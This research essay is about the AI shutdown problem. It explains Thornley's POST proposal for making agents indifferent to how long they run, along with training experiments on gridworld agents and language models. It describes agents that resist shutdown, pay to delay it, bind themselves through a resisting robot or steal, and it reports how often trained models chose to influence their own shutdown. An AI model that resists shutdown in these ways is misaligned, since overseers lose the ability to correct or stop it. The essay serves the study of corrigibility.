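Nate Soares and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2015, and Thornley has since proved more general ones. One of Thornley's covers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad disputes one of the theorem's six assumptions, that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. An agent that respects people's wishes would care, and would also take a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on could do harm. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a forecast about capable AI in general, but Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to instil that respect.

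### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random between them. On this definition, someone who always takes the egg over the album out of habit prefers the egg. The definition suits an engineering project, because developers can observe choices and reward them.

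The table compares an agent that only wants to make as much money as possible with an agent that satisfies POST.

| Options | Money maximizer | POST agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long life with $2, or long life with $1 | Takes the $2 | Takes the $2 |
| Short life with $1, or long life with $1 | Either | Chooses at random |
| Short life with $1, or long life with $2 | Long life | Chooses at random |
| Short life with $2, or long life with $1 | Short life | Chooses at random |
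| Short life with $1, or long life with $1 million | Long life | Chooses at random |

The last row shows how wide the gap is. Sixty dollars settled the choice between the egg and the album, but no sum creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths. If the agent can also compare any two trajectories of the same length, its options fall into the separate classes that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

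### Rewarding random choices

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't teach an agent to choose at random, because when an agent can always tell what state it is in, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley's method therefore has the agent face the same environment many times in a row without being able to observe or remember its earlier choices. The more often it has already chosen a length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again.

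In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns the reward

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Dividing by m means that a long life doesn't earn more just because it offers more coins.

Suppose there are two rounds and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Choosing the same length twice earns 1.949 in total, and choosing different lengths earns 2.054. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't tell the first round from the second, so it can only fix a probability of choosing the long life and use it in both rounds. A probability of one half maximizes the chance of choosing different lengths and earns 2.001 on average.

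To evaluate the trained agents, the researchers use two measures. The first is neutrality, the entropy of the distribution over lengths:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if they are equally likely and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. The second measure is usefulness:

usefulness = Σ P(l) · (average coins collected at length l) / (most the agent could collect at length l).

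In one example, the agent moves around a small grid and shuts down after two steps, unless it presses a button that delays shutdown by one step. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 4 if it does. An agent that always presses the button and takes the coin worth 4 scores 1 on usefulness and 0 on neutrality. An agent that presses it half the time, and takes the best available coin either way, scores 1 on both.

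### Results in gridworlds and language models

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tried the method on simple agents in grids like this one, and the agents learned to be both useful and neutral. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones. It used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, with 32 rounds in each grid.

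| Training | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, Thornley's reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher usefulness surprised the researchers because the agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids. They suspect that random choices keep an agent from memorizing those grids. Usefulness compares each agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose, so higher usefulness doesn't mean that the agents collected more coins overall.

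Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B (2024), on multiple-choice versions of the grids. In 1,000 test questions, the model chose the best long life 436 times and the best short life 564 times, and never chose a worse option. After training with an ordinary reward, it chose the long life every time. The long life always offered more coins, by an amount that varied between questions, so the experiment was a kind of sweetening test. If the model had been exactly indifferent between 40 coins in a short life and 45 in a long one, it would have reliably chosen the long life when it offered 55. Its choices instead stayed close to random, as expected if it had a preferential gap.

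A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* extends the method to Qwen3-8B (2025) and Llama-3.1-8B (2024), with 2,048 training questions and 500 test questions about new kinds of tasks. Training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing a long life from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the worse option of either length.

### From random choices to allowing shutdown

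An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would not be safe. Thornley replies that a capable agent can't completely rule out any length of time before shutdown. It will therefore see resisting and allowing shutdown as lotteries over the same lengths, with different probabilities, rather than as a choice between two lengths. He needs further premises to say how the agent chooses between such lotteries.

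First, Thornley extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths. One of the three conditions he uses for this is Negative Dominance, which Lederman challenges with his marbles and matchsticks. Next, Thornley assumes that an agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another, a condition Thornley calls Neutrality.

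Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Probability that it comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because for each length it makes one more paperclip that way.

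This reasoning works whenever resisting uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goals, which Thornley thinks is almost always. One exception is an agent that takes its survival as evidence of its power. If it expects to make 10 paperclips after resisting successfully, resisting is no longer worse for both lengths. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. This answer depends on a guess about what such an agent would infer.

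Neutrality doesn't settle every choice. It doesn't say, for instance, whether an agent should earn $1 now or invest for $3 later, since investing is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent satisfies all four axioms when it compares lotteries of a single length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it satisfies a weak form of independence that concerns only indifference. He also uses its indifference between certain even gambles to put the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. He then proves that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

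Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X yields if the agent's life has length l, and u_l is its utility function for that length. The agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If utility equals dollars, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down, although it may know perfectly well that it could.

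This sum ranks any two lotteries over the same lengths. In deployment the agent faces only choices between such lotteries, so Thornley remarks that its preferences there are complete. The gaps appear in training, and in deployment they make the agent disregard the probabilities of different lengths.

### Do the language models stop paying to delay shutdown?

The later experiments tested part of this reasoning. Researchers gave the two trained models 500 questions in which the models could make a longer life more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of life, as in the paperclip example.

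| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Questions where that was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% → 29.7% | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% → 22.7% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

The models had trained only on choices without risk, so this is evidence that the training carries over. But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay. If Qwen picked its answers at random according to these probabilities, it would still pay about three times in ten, which on Thornley's definition means it lacks a preference between paying and not paying. The results in the second column are better, but they apply to a model that always gives its most likely answer.

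In further tests, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score for each length, as Neutrality requires. Llama was reluctant even then, so it may have learned a broader aversion to influencing shutdown.

### Would money pumps undo the training?

An agent with incomplete preferences might notice that they expose it to money pumps, and complete them. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid money pumps by resolute choice instead, and for his purposes it doesn't matter whether resolute choice is rational. He concedes in *The Shutdown Problem* that the agent could protect itself just as well by completing its preferences, so developers have to make sure that it doesn't.

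As far as the gaps go, this answer seems adequate. Petersen's rule keeps an agent away from dominated plans, and in deployment a POST agent's preferences are complete anyway. The harder problem is independence, which neutral agents violate, as Thornley shows in a footnote. His example works as a decision tree that starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent earns $1 in total and shuts down late. If it lands tails, the agent has a choice:

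| Choice after tails | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 80% chance, $1 in total | 20% chance, $6 in total |
| Resist | 20% chance, $1 in total | 80% chance, $5 in total |

After tails, the agent prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, because allowing earns as much if shutdown comes early and more if it comes late. Before the toss, however, it prefers the plan to resist after tails. Late shutdown could also follow heads, where the agent earns only $1, and resisting after tails makes that case a smaller share of the total chance of late shutdown. If shutdown comes late, the plan to resist earns $2.78 on average, compared with $1.83 for the plan to allow shutdown.

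The agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before the toss, for example by building a robot that will resist for it, or to change its preferences. Thornley expects both to take a lot of resources. He adds that a neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest resources and would not use more to hide what it was doing, so people could notice and shut the agent down.

But a resolute agent doesn't need a robot. Before the toss, it can adopt a plan to resist, and it can carry out that plan after tails even though by then it prefers to allow shutdown. Thornley's defence against money pumps could therefore produce the behaviour that he wants to prevent. His earlier policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down is safer here, as is Petersen's rule, because neither makes an agent act against its present preference. Developers would have to train an agent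 to let its past choices guide it only when its preferences leave a decision open.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents perform badly. He compares them to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that it could live longer and collect more coins. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, it collects 3 on average when it could have had 4. If the larger coin were worth 400, it would collect 201 on average instead of 400.

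In a similar comparison that Thornley discusses, a tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life with more coins, so its reasoning doesn't conflict with its preferences. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but the user may still want the 400 coins.

A better reply is that the agent chooses at random only when it can be certain of the length it picks. In deployment it would plan ahead and invest, as in the example above. This reduces the problem without removing it. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it keeps running afterwards. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it only 1% likely, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The neutral agent steals, because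 stealing leaves it a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down early.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents are reckless in this way. He says that since they don't resist shutdown, people can switch them off and retrain them to care about the law. That works for mistakes that people notice and can recover from.

Nobody has yet measured how much performance neutral agents lose overall. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score leaves this out, and they plan to test how well neutral agents do when length counts. Some loss is unavoidable, because the proposal is meant to prevent agents from prolonging their lives whenever that would earn more. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous ways, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown how likely that is.

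### Incomplete preferences in the people an AI serves

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for incompleteness on different grounds, focusing on gaps in the preferences of the people an AI learns from. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting people say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrationality, which can give it less reason to defer to that person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI's model of human preferences must allow for gaps.

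For shutdown itself, they propose giving up continuity instead of completeness. Their AI would give shutdown instructions absolute priority over its other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could justify disobeying an instruction to shut down.
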